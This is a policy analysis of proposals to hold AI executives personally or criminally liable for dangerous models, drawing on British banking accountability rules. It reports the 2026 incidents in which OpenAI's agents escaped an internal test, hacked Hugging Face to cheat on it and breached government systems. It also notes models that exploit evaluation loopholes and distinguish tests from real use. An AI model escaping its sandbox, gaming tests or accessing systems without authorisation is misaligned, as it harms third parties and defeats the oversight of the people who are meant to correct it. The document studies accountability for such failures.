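American finance has a much tougher attestation rule. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful. But accounts have detailed standards, while a statement that a model is adequately tested is mostly a judgment, so an officer could sign it sincerely after a bad assessment and commit no crime. Attestations are therefore good at preventing lies about whether a company ran a test, but much less useful against poor tests. Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes some named senior managers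 criminally liable if their company fails to give the regulator information, has a similar limit.

### Failing to prevent harm

A legislator who cares about the quality of a company's precautions could make it a crime to fail to prevent harm. Slabe proposes such an offence for AI companies, based on a 2023 British law on failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence.

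Deployment would include internal use, which matters because one of the most serious incidents so far did not involve a released product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part.

Slabe's offence applies only to companies. He argues that a conviction still affects the officers "whose careers and reputations are on the line", but the evidence from auditing suggests that reputation is a fairly weak incentive. He also led the introduction of Australian workplace manslaughter offences that do apply to company officers, who face up to 25 years in prison. A personal version of his AI offence could borrow the test in *Park*, so that an officer with authority over a release would be guilty if she failed to ensure that precautions were reasonable. Leaving the burden of proof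 on the prosecution would be fairer in a personal offence, because an officer who has left the company may no longer have access to the records that would clear her.

The European Parliament has also raised the idea of making senior managers of online platforms personally liable for serious and persistent non-compliance. It did so in a November 2025 resolution on protecting children online, which passed by 483 votes to 92. The resolution mostly concerned social media, though it also called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions. It is not binding, and it doesn't cover the systemic-risk duties in the AI Act.

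Holding managers liable only for persistent breaches gives them fair warning, because they learn from the first finding against the company what they have to fix. That makes sense for a platform that keeps ignoring rules on age checks. For systemic risk, the warning could come too late, since the first serious failure might be the catastrophe the law was supposed to prevent.

### Releasing a dangerous model

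The incidents of summer 2026 led to a more targeted American proposal. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to hack anyone. A former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit told Johnson that he wouldn't pursue charges under the law as it stands.

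Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend that law through an AI Agent Accountability Act. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the operator of an agent would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. The developer would be liable if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and state attorneys general could prosecute alongside the federal government.

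According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley described the aim as liability for "reckless" design. The developer test in 葉's account is stricter, because it covers someone who should have known about a risk but may never have thought about it, whereas a reckless person knows about the risk and ignores it. The difference matters a great deal to an executive facing prison. It might matter less for hacking, because the leading developers can hardly deny knowing by now that their agents can do it. One lawyer Johnson interviewed argued that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly claim ignorance. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

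It is less clear that the bill would reach executives. 葉 reports that Murphy said they could face jail, but the provisions 葉 describes apply to operators and developers, and the developer of a frontier model is normally a company. An executive might be liable under the general rules on people who take part in a company's crime. If the senators want to be sure that executives are covered, the bill should specify which officers it applies to and what they must have known.

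The bill's status is also uncertain. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, said the senators had "announced" it. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described plans to introduce it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had already introduced it. None of the three reported a vote.

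Another Hawley bill, the GUARD Act, has got further. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. As first introduced, the bill set these penalties as fines of up to $100,000 per offence, which are trivial for a large developer and carry no risk of prison for anyone.

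In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, the entrepreneur Tsetis (2026) proposes holding leaders personally liable when they knowingly release a system that poses serious risks, when they underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, and when they hide problems from regulators or the public. He doesn't say whether the liability should be civil or criminal. The second situation is unusual because it covers budgets, which often reflect an executive's priorities better than anything she signs. In the power-grid example, a chief executive who had refused to pay for enough testers could be liable even if she never saw a warning.

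### Building a forbidden system

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would punish people for building certain AI systems, however careful they were. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

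*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, proposes penalties for violating or circumventing the ban or the pause, or attempting to. Entities would face the "corporate death penalty", and people would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* interprets the "corporate death penalty" as forced closure and the prison penalty as applying to "the individuals in charge".

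However, the summary doesn't mention executives or set out a standard of fault. "Any person" could just as well mean the engineer who starts a training run on the chief executive's orders. Cappelletti (2026) writes in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the 20-year maximum applies only "in some cases", so the bill may well distinguish between offenders in ways the summary omits.

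Unlike the other triggers, a flat ban wouldn't require a court to decide whether anyone's precautions were reasonable, but it is difficult to define what is banned. The bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, so a developer could commit the crime by accident unless prosecutors had to prove that the developer knew what the model would become. The ban would be easier to enforce against individuals if it were based on something an engineer can know before training starts, such as the amount of computing power.

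Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. After the Hugging Face incident, two House members from different parties introduced the more conventional AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a dangerous model shut down. Developers would face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

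| Proposal | Conduct punished | Who is liable | Fault required | Heaviest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before August 2024 | False certification to the state | The person who certifies | Knowing falsehood | Four years in prison | Amended, then vetoed |
| Slabe's offence | Failure to prevent serious harm by an AI system | The company | None to prove, but reasonable precautions are a defence | Criminal conviction, with court-ordered reforms | Published proposal |
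| European Parliament resolution | Serious and persistent breaches of child-protection rules | Senior managers | Not specified | Not specified | Non-binding |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Hacking by an AI agent | Operators and developers; executives uncertain | For developers, no reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known | Prison, according to Murphy | Announced October 2026 |
| Tsetis's proposal | Knowing release, neglect of safety teams, concealment | Executives | Mostly knowledge | Left open | Published proposal |
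| Sanders and Casar bill | Building superintelligence or breaking the pause | Any person or entity | Not given in the summary | 20 years in prison; closure of the company | Unveiled September 2026 |

### The arguments for personal liability

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has argued that fines on AI companies are too small to matter to them. This is true of the fines in current law, but it supports larger fines as much as it supports personal liability. An advocate of personal liability also has to argue that fines large enough to deter would exceed what a company can pay, or that managers gain from risks that are bad for the company. Both claims are plausible for AI developers.

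The economist Dean Baker makes a more practical case in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (2026). He argues that companies are failing to control a product they know to be dangerous, and that their managers should face possible prosecution and jail. He would prefer sensible regulation but doesn't trust the Trump administration to provide it, and he thinks existing laws already cover any damage AI causes. That last claim is too optimistic, at least for hacking, because intent is hard to prove.

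His comparison with drunk drivers is good in some ways. A drunk driver doesn't intend to hit anybody, but the law punishes her for taking the risk, even if she gets home safely. But drivers know the legal limit, and the police can measure their blood alcohol. There is no agreed limit for how dangerous a model can be before releasing it becomes a crime. Until there is, an AI version of drink-driving law would work best for conduct that is equally easy to check, such as releasing a model without running a required test.

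Tsetis bases his argument on his experience at Nutrafol, a hair-growth supplement company that he co-founded and ran for almost a decade, knowing he could be held personally responsible if its products caused harm. He says this kept him awake at night and made him a better manager. He knew from a safety checklist what to test, but because he was personally responsible, he also worried about what wasn't on the list. He made sure he heard about problems early and was willing to slow down even when money was at stake.

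He now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. This makes his support for liability more striking, since liability could cost these companies money. But his investments also give him a reason to want the public to trust AI, and as an investor he wouldn't face prison himself.

Tsetis's own industry is weaker evidence than he suggests. American supplement makers are subject to the same food and drug law under which Park was convicted, yet Tucker and colleagues (2018) counted 776 supplements in which the FDA had found undeclared drugs between 2007 and 2016. Personal liability may well have made Tsetis careful, but it didn't deter many of his competitors, probably because few of them expected to be prosecuted.

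### The objections

Executives who face prison may become too cautious. Suppose our executive would pay EUR 20 million to stay out of prison, and thinks that approving a launch carries a 1% risk of a wrongful conviction. On average, that risk is as bad for her as losing EUR 200,000, which cancels out her bonus for launching on time. She might then block a model worth EUR 50 million to the company and even more to its users. Slabe shares this worry, which is one reason he rejects strict criminal liability. Most activities with strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste, have narrow benefits, so society loses little if the rule discourages some of them, whereas the benefits of AI are much wider.

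Advocates of personal liability can answer that a careful executive has nothing to fear if the law requires fault, and that some extra caution would be welcome when bonuses encourage risk-taking. This is convincing where good practice is well established, but less so for new kinds of model, because nobody can tell the executive in advance what a court will consider reasonable. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a list of tests that count as adequate until it updates the list.

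Personal liability could also drive away the people a company most needs. A talented safety researcher has plenty of other offers and may not want a job in which she could go to prison for someone else's decision. The company might then hire a person with less to lose or less understanding of the risk. Higher pay would help, as would penalizing whoever can approve a release instead of the safety staff who advise on it. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, the harshest of the proposals, but presumably because they want superintelligence banned, so their support doesn't show that they would accept jobs that carry personal liability. Britain's experience with senior bankers is better evidence of whether liability makes people leave.

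I find it harder to answer the objection that executives will stop looking for bad news.

If the law punishes only those who knew about a danger, ignorance becomes a defence, and a chief executive might prefer to hear about safety problems in vague terms or not at all. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its test records and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. Its lawyers might have advised against that search if its executives could have gone to prison for what the search found.

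Tsetis claims the opposite, that personal exposure made him want to hear about problems early. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the standard of fault. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, or one that covers what an executive should have known, ignorance doesn't protect her, so she has a reason to look for problems, but she still has a reason to keep quiet about what she finds. Legislators could counter that by punishing concealment more severely than the original mistake, and by protecting executives who report an incident promptly, much as the CMA protects directors whose companies confess to a cartel.

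Executives would also produce paperwork to defend themselves. An officer who had to sign a statement like the one in SB 1047 would probably ask everyone below her to sign one first, as many American executives do before they certify their accounts. This can turn up real problems, but it also spreads the blame. Slabe replies that a prosecution would publicly test the safeguards themselves, so extensive paperwork would count for little if they were poor. That argument assumes the court can tell good safeguards from poor ones.

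Prosecutors might also choose their targets for political reasons. Baker supports criminal liability, but he expects that after a major incident the Trump administration's attorney general would threaten a prosecution mainly to extract a payment from the company. The Hawley and Murphy bill would spread the power to prosecute among state attorneys general. This would make it harder for one administration to protect its friends, but it would also allow many more officials to bring weak cases for publicity.

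Governments can abuse corporate fines too, but a threat of prison gives them more leverage over the person who decides. An official could threaten to prosecute a chief executive unless the company dropped a safeguard that the government found inconvenient. A narrow offence with a clear standard of fault would leave less room for such threats, and so would requiring an independent regulator to find a breach first. Both limits would also make it harder to convict executives who deserve it.

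## Could a regulator prove a case against an individual AI executive?

A law that punishes AI executives would achieve little if no authority could prove a case under it. In a hypothetical example, a developer in California is about to release an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. On Wednesday the safety team warns the head of product that in 3 of 200 test runs the agent tried to enter systems it had no permission to use, and asks her for two more weeks of testing. On Friday she approves the release and adds some monitoring. Six weeks later a customer in Germany asks the agent to collect data on hospital prices, and it breaks into the computers of an Australian hospital.

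No AI law yet makes her personally liable, and the bills prompted by the incidents of summer 2026 haven't passed. Suppose a new law covers whoever controls a release and punishes them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm, much like the test for senior managers in British banking. A regulator would have to show that she owed this duty, that she knew or should have known about the danger, that she acted unreasonably, and that this caused the break-in. The regulator would usually have to show that its account is more likely than not to be true in order to fine her, while a prosecutor would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt to imprison her.

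### Her duty and her knowledge

A regulator can easily prove an executive's duty if the company's records show that she alone approves releases. This is harder if a committee of six approved the release in question, because each member can argue that it would have gone ahead without their vote.

If she read the warning, it proves that she knew about the three test runs, but not that she expected the agent to break into a hospital. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal analysis of crimes committed through AI agents, Krook (2026) thinks this is a serious obstacle. Negligence requires foreseeable harm, and developers can argue that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous system would do.

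Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, disagree. They point out that courts ask whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Since agents are known to exceed their instructions, their unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. On this view, the head of product only had to foresee that the agent might enter someone's system without permission.

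Blycha and colleagues have the better argument here, because the warning described almost the same behaviour. But the precedents they cite for this point come mainly from civil negligence. To convict her of recklessness, a prosecutor would have to prove that she was personally aware of a substantial risk, so it matters what she was told. If the safety team's figures passed through two managers and reached her as "minor containment issues, mitigations in place", she may honestly have thought the problem was small.

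### The unreasonable step

Approving a release after a warning can be reasonable. Safety teams probably raise concerns about most models, so a company that waited until nobody had any would rarely release one. The regulator has to say what a competent executive would have done instead, such as waiting two weeks or limiting the agent to a few customers. The monitoring she added counts in her favour, unless she knew that nobody would read the alerts.

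She will also point to what other companies do. Krook explains that under English law a professional isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of her peers accepts as proper, as long as the practice is logically defensible. If three rivals had released agents with similar test results, she would have a good defence. In theory a whole industry can't excuse itself by being equally careless, but a judge would need a lot of confidence to find every leading developer's practice illogical.

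### Did the step cause the break-in?

Suppose the regulator argues that her mistake was skipping the two weeks of testing. Experts testify that the tests would have had a 60% chance of revealing the fault, and that engineers would then have had a 70% chance of fixing it before release. Testing would therefore have had a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.7) of preventing the break-in. The regulator loses even under the civil standard, although it has proved that she skipped tests that might well have protected the hospital.

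Sixty per cent may be too high. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers can miss dangerous capabilities before release. They also describe evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and hard to assess. The head of product could argue that the agent would have passed the extra tests.

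The regulator could instead argue that she should have refused the release altogether. Causation is then much easier to prove, because the customer would not have had this version of the agent. But the regulator has to show that no reasonable executive would have released it, a much stronger claim than that she should have tested it longer.

The executive could blame the customer if the customer had deliberately got around the agent's safeguards. Krook would allow this defence only when the attempt was sophisticated, so that developers can't build weak safeguards and then blame users for defeating them. It wouldn't help her here, because the customer only asked for prices.

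A legislator could avoid most of these difficulties by punishing the unreasonable step whether or not any harm follows, and considering the harm only when setting the penalty.

### Which country could act?

Australian police could investigate the break-in, since the country's computer crime laws cover conduct abroad that has results in Australia. But the main offences require intent, which she didn't have. Australia would also have to extradite her, which normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. The European Commission could question the company, as it has done over the 2026 incidents, but it couldn't fine her. Krook notes that Britain has extended its law on corporate crime to more conduct abroad, including fraud and bribery, but this law makes companies liable, not individuals.

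The authorities where an executive lives and works are in a much better position than authorities elsewhere, because they can demand her documents and collect a fine from her. Most of the leading Western developers are American, so personal liability for their executives will depend mainly on American state and federal law.

### The problem of many hands

The head of product approved an agent that thousands of people had helped make, and each of their choices may have been sensible. Business ethicists call this the *problem of many hands*, in which a company causes harm but so many people contributed that no individual is clearly responsible.

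Krook argues that AI agents make the problem worse, because usually no one at the company intends or foresees the harm. He considers five scenarios with four possible culprits each, and in only one of the 20 combinations does he find the culprit clearly liable, when a user deliberately has an agent commit a crime. This count exaggerates the gap in liability, since one of the four culprits is always the AI agent, which the law can't punish. Still, the developer isn't clearly liable in any scenario.

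Krook's solution for developers draws on *systems intentionality*, an Australian approach in which courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. Elise Bant, the law professor who developed it, compares the search for a guilty individual in a large automated company to a game of "Where's Wally?" (UWA's *Catching corporate fraud*). Krook quotes similar reasoning from the High Court of Australia's 2024 decision in *Productivity Partners*. If the people who control a company authorise a system, the company is responsible for what its staff and automated processes do as part of that system. An AI developer with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could therefore count as reckless, even if no single employee was.

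Attributing the system to the company would help a regulator fine the company, but it wouldn't establish a case against the head of product, because the court wouldn't need to find out who designed the system. Krook intends this, since he wants developers to be liable "as a group, rather than as individuals".

However, the same Australian case led to an individual being held liable. A training college had dropped two checks that protected people from being enrolled in courses they didn't want or couldn't complete, and enrolments soared. The High Court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, and the liability of a senior executive who had taken part in the change and knew the essential facts, even if he didn't think of the conduct as unconscionable. A regulator could use the same reasoning against an AI executive who knowingly removed a safeguard. It would work less well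 against one who never built the safeguard, because there would be no obvious decision to challenge. An AI developer may also be facing a new danger, whereas the college already knew what its checks prevented.

Thousands of people contribute to a model, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible. This problem of many hands is smaller if liability depends on who could have stopped the release, because usually only one executive or a small committee can approve a release.

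### What the OpenAI incidents show

The incidents of summer 2026 are a test of whether an outsider can trace a failure to a decision, though they mostly involved models OpenAI was testing internally rather than released products. In the July test that led to the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure its models' true abilities, according to its technical report. The models entered OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and OpenAI describes their actions as unintended.

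OpenAI's agents also entered government systems. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that in June the agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but didn't access individual medical records. *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports incidents involving the US education and commerce departments and the SEC, which all happened without the company's knowledge. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a court finding that OpenAI or anyone who works there broke the law in these incidents.

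Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, put together a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures:

- On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet in ways it wasn't allowed to, but didn't shut anything down.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
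- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 23 July, three days after confirming that its own models were involved, OpenAI shut down the research models.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July comes closest to the hypothetical approval, because it came soon after a serious warning. But the timeline doesn't show who made it, what they knew about the earlier alerts, or why they thought the fixes were good enough. So an outsider can't establish who owed the duty or whether that person acted unreasonably. The warnings may also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The staff who saw the alert in June were looking at odd behaviour inside a test, and may have had no reason to expect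 an attack on another company.

The outside investigation couldn't fill these gaps. Three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research had six days to examine over a thousand transcripts and more than a million message board entries (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning in May. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The public therefore knows very little about what managers were thinking, although it knows a lot about what the agents did.

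Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators should start from management's decisions, because focusing on the models' behaviour risks building the company's defence for it. Their argument holds for personal liability, because explaining the harm as something unexpected the models did excuses everyone who worked on them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders for parties the state can't yet identify. The state has not named any executive, though it could add individuals later. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that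 OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. An executive accused of acting unreasonably would probably make the same argument.

An earlier suit, filed by Florida's attorney general in June, named both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they ignored safety warnings (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The allegations are unproven and concern harm to ChatGPT's users, not the hacking incidents. Australia's prime minister said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

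### Charges that are easier to prove

A regulator could avoid many of these difficulties by charging an executive with something narrower than a bad decision about risk.

| Charge | What the authority must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a regulator | She made a false statement and knew it was false | She relied on what her staff told her |
| Ignoring a written threshold | A test result crossed the threshold, and she knowingly approved the release anyway | The rule allowed exceptions |
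| Failing to report an incident | She had a duty to report it, knew about it and missed the deadline | The incident didn't meet the legal definition |
| Misjudging an uncertain risk | A reasonable executive would have decided differently | Experts disagreed, and rivals did the same |

The first three charges depend mostly on documents and dates, while the last depends on expert opinion. Two American cybersecurity cases show the difference. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former chief security officer of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime, because he had hidden a data breach from the authorities. He wasn't on trial for the weak security that let the hackers in. When the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security after a hacking campaign, a judge dismissed most of the case in 2024. The main claim to survive was that a security statement on the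 company's website was misleading, and the SEC dropped that too in 2025.

A charge of failing to report an incident depends on how the law defines an incident. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer count separately. The hospital break-in might not qualify if no patient was harmed. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach almost three months after it happened, and OpenAI has apologised for not notifying the government promptly after discovering it.

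Reporting deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident also give companies a reason not to look for incidents, so a personal duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

Public disclosures are harder to use as evidence of concealment. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The gap is easy to explain to a jury, but a prosecutor would still have to show that an executive had a duty to disclose the remaining incidents or misled people by omitting them.

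Like the attestation rules, the charges that are easier to prove don't cover an executive who tests a model badly but honestly. Even so, requiring executives to report honestly gives regulators a better chance of stopping the next release in time.

### Safety frameworks as a standard of conduct

A regulator can charge an executive with ignoring a threshold only if one exists, and companies already write some of their own. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Suppose the framework in the example bars the release of any agent that tries to enter forbidden systems in more than 1 of 200 test runs, unless the chief executive signs an exception. The warning reported attempts in 3 of 200 runs, and nobody signed an exception. The regulator then doesn't need experts to argue about what was reasonable, because the head of product approved a release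 that her company's framework prohibited.

A rule like this is good evidence because the company wrote it before the launch, before it had anyone to defend. California's complaint against OpenAI already alleges that the company failed to comply with its internal policies. A legislature could extend this approach to individuals by creating a presumption that an executive who knowingly approves a release in breach of the framework has failed to take reasonable steps. She should still be able to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a faulty test produced all three results.

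New York's law already gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, and personal liability would give them another. The executives who approve a framework are often the people a clear threshold would expose to liability, so the next version might say only that the company "will consider containment results and apply appropriate mitigations", which is too vague for anyone to be convicted of breaching. Companies like flexibility even without personal liability. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies have sensible commercial reasons for including such a clause, but an accused executive could also cite it in their defence.

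Vague frameworks would also weaken safety within companies. An engineer who objects to a launch has a stronger case if she can point to a numerical limit the company has promised not to exceed.

A legislator could require numerical thresholds for certain dangers, or let the regulator apply a comparable developer's threshold to any company that hasn't set one. Companies could respond by choosing thresholds that are precise but far too lenient, such as 1 run in 10. To prevent this, the regulator would have to review the thresholds before a release, which requires the same technical expertise as judging the release itself.

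## What happened where managers were made personally accountable?

No country has yet punished the head of an AI developer for a dangerous model, but managers in other industries have been personally accountable for years. Britain and Australia hold senior bankers accountable for the parts of the business they run, and South Korea can imprison the heads of companies whose workers die. A firm can produce new paperwork for such a law within weeks, but it is harder to change how managers behave and hardest to reduce the harm that prompted the law.

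### How the British regime works

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

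According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), a person needs a regulator's approval before taking a top job, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee. The firm must write a *statement of responsibilities* listing what that person is responsible for, and a *responsibilities map* of its whole management, which should reveal any risk that nobody is responsible for. It must assign some duties, such as those for whistleblowing and outsourcing, to a senior manager. The firm itself certifies each year that lower-level staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs, and it must get references covering the previous six years when it hires them.

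Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under control and follows the rules. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban her, but must prove that she didn't do what someone in her post could reasonably be expected to do. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but dropped this before the regime began. FCA rules forbid the firm to pay the fine for her. A senior manager whose reckless decision brings down a bank can also go to prison for up to seven years, though there is no known prosecution for this.

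Suppose these rules applied to the AI developer in the earlier examples. The head of risk would need approval before starting, and her statement would make her responsible for testing models before release. She could still delegate the power-grid test. She would probably have acted reasonably if she had picked competent people, given them enough time and computing power, and read their results, but she would risk a sanction if she never asked what they had found. The PRA also considers a firm's size and complexity, so it would expect more elaborate checks from a developer with 5,000 employees than from one with 50.

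### What changed in British finance

For its evaluation, the PRA interviewed practitioners, surveyed its own supervisors and sent a questionnaire to 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied. Of the senior managers responsible for implementing the regime, 94% said it had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the departments that administer it.

The paperwork and routines did improve. 94% of firms reported better handovers when one manager replaced another, and 79% reported clearer board responsibilities. These are real benefits. A new manager, for example, can't fix an inherited problem without knowing about it.

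The evidence on behaviour is weaker because respondents were telling their own regulator whether its policy worked. The PRA itself advises caution for this reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 financial institutions. That is a smaller problem. A larger sample wouldn't have made respondents more candid, and 120 firms can represent an industry fairly well if the PRA chose them carefully and most of them answered.

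The PRA also cites a survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. The share who agreed that their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence than executives' own accounts, because employees have less reason to flatter the regulator. However, the range of employees surveyed widened between those years, and there was no comparison with similar workers outside the regime.

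The PRA found no clear effect of the accountability regime on pay. Between 2014 and 2018, banks and insurers reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut somebody's variable pay, but the rules requiring such cuts were older than the regime.

The PRA also did not try to measure whether banks failed less often or customers lost less money. Even if it had found an improvement, it would be hard to credit the senior managers regime, because British banks also had to hold more capital and separate their high-street business from investment banking, and they had recently paid very large fines for rigging markets. Any of these could have made bankers more careful.

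### Few punishments

The regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that by September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The PRA had investigated 26 people since January 2016, but its completed cases mostly concerned breaches of older rules. Firms notified the PRA of disciplinary action against senior managers 16 times in about four and a half years, although there were about 7,850 senior posts.

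Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, received the one fine, £642,430 in 2018, for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on him for misleading the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases concerned something he had done himself, which is much easier to prove than a failure to manage other people's work. Cases about such management failures are rare, though one example is the PRA's 2023 fine on a former technology chief of the bank TSB.

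A regime with so few punishments may still work. The PRA describes it mainly as a tool for supervision, and about 70% of its supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. Sam Woods, who headed the PRA at the time, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each of their priorities. The AI Office could ask a provider the same question today, but it can't end the career of an AI developer's head of risk the way the British regulator can end a banker's. The British evidence can't show how much of the benefit would remain without that threat.

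The UK government is now making the regime lighter. After a 2025 consultation that drew 58 responses, its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) set out a plan to halve the administrative burden. The plan would remove yearly certification of less senior staff from the statute and let the regulators design a replacement. Firms could fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. It would also move the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from legislation to the regulators' rulebooks. These changes need an act of Parliament, which the government promised to introduce when time allowed. The regulators made some smaller changes under their existing powers in April 2026.

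Many firms had complained that certification required thousands of assessments a year and that the certificate had become a formality. Few wanted to abolish senior managers' accountability, and the government is keeping it. For AI developers, this suggests starting by holding a few people who control releases accountable and leaving out the engineers below them.

### Bankers who use AI

British regulators have decided to apply these rules to AI rather than write new ones. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* criticised that approach. The committee concluded that the regulators weren't doing enough about the risks, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers must do to avoid blame for harm caused by AI.

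The Bank of England denied that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury replied that existing rules already require firms to manage technology risks. A separate FCA review of AI in retail finance, the Mills Review, then left the senior managers regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* anticipated some clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous systems.

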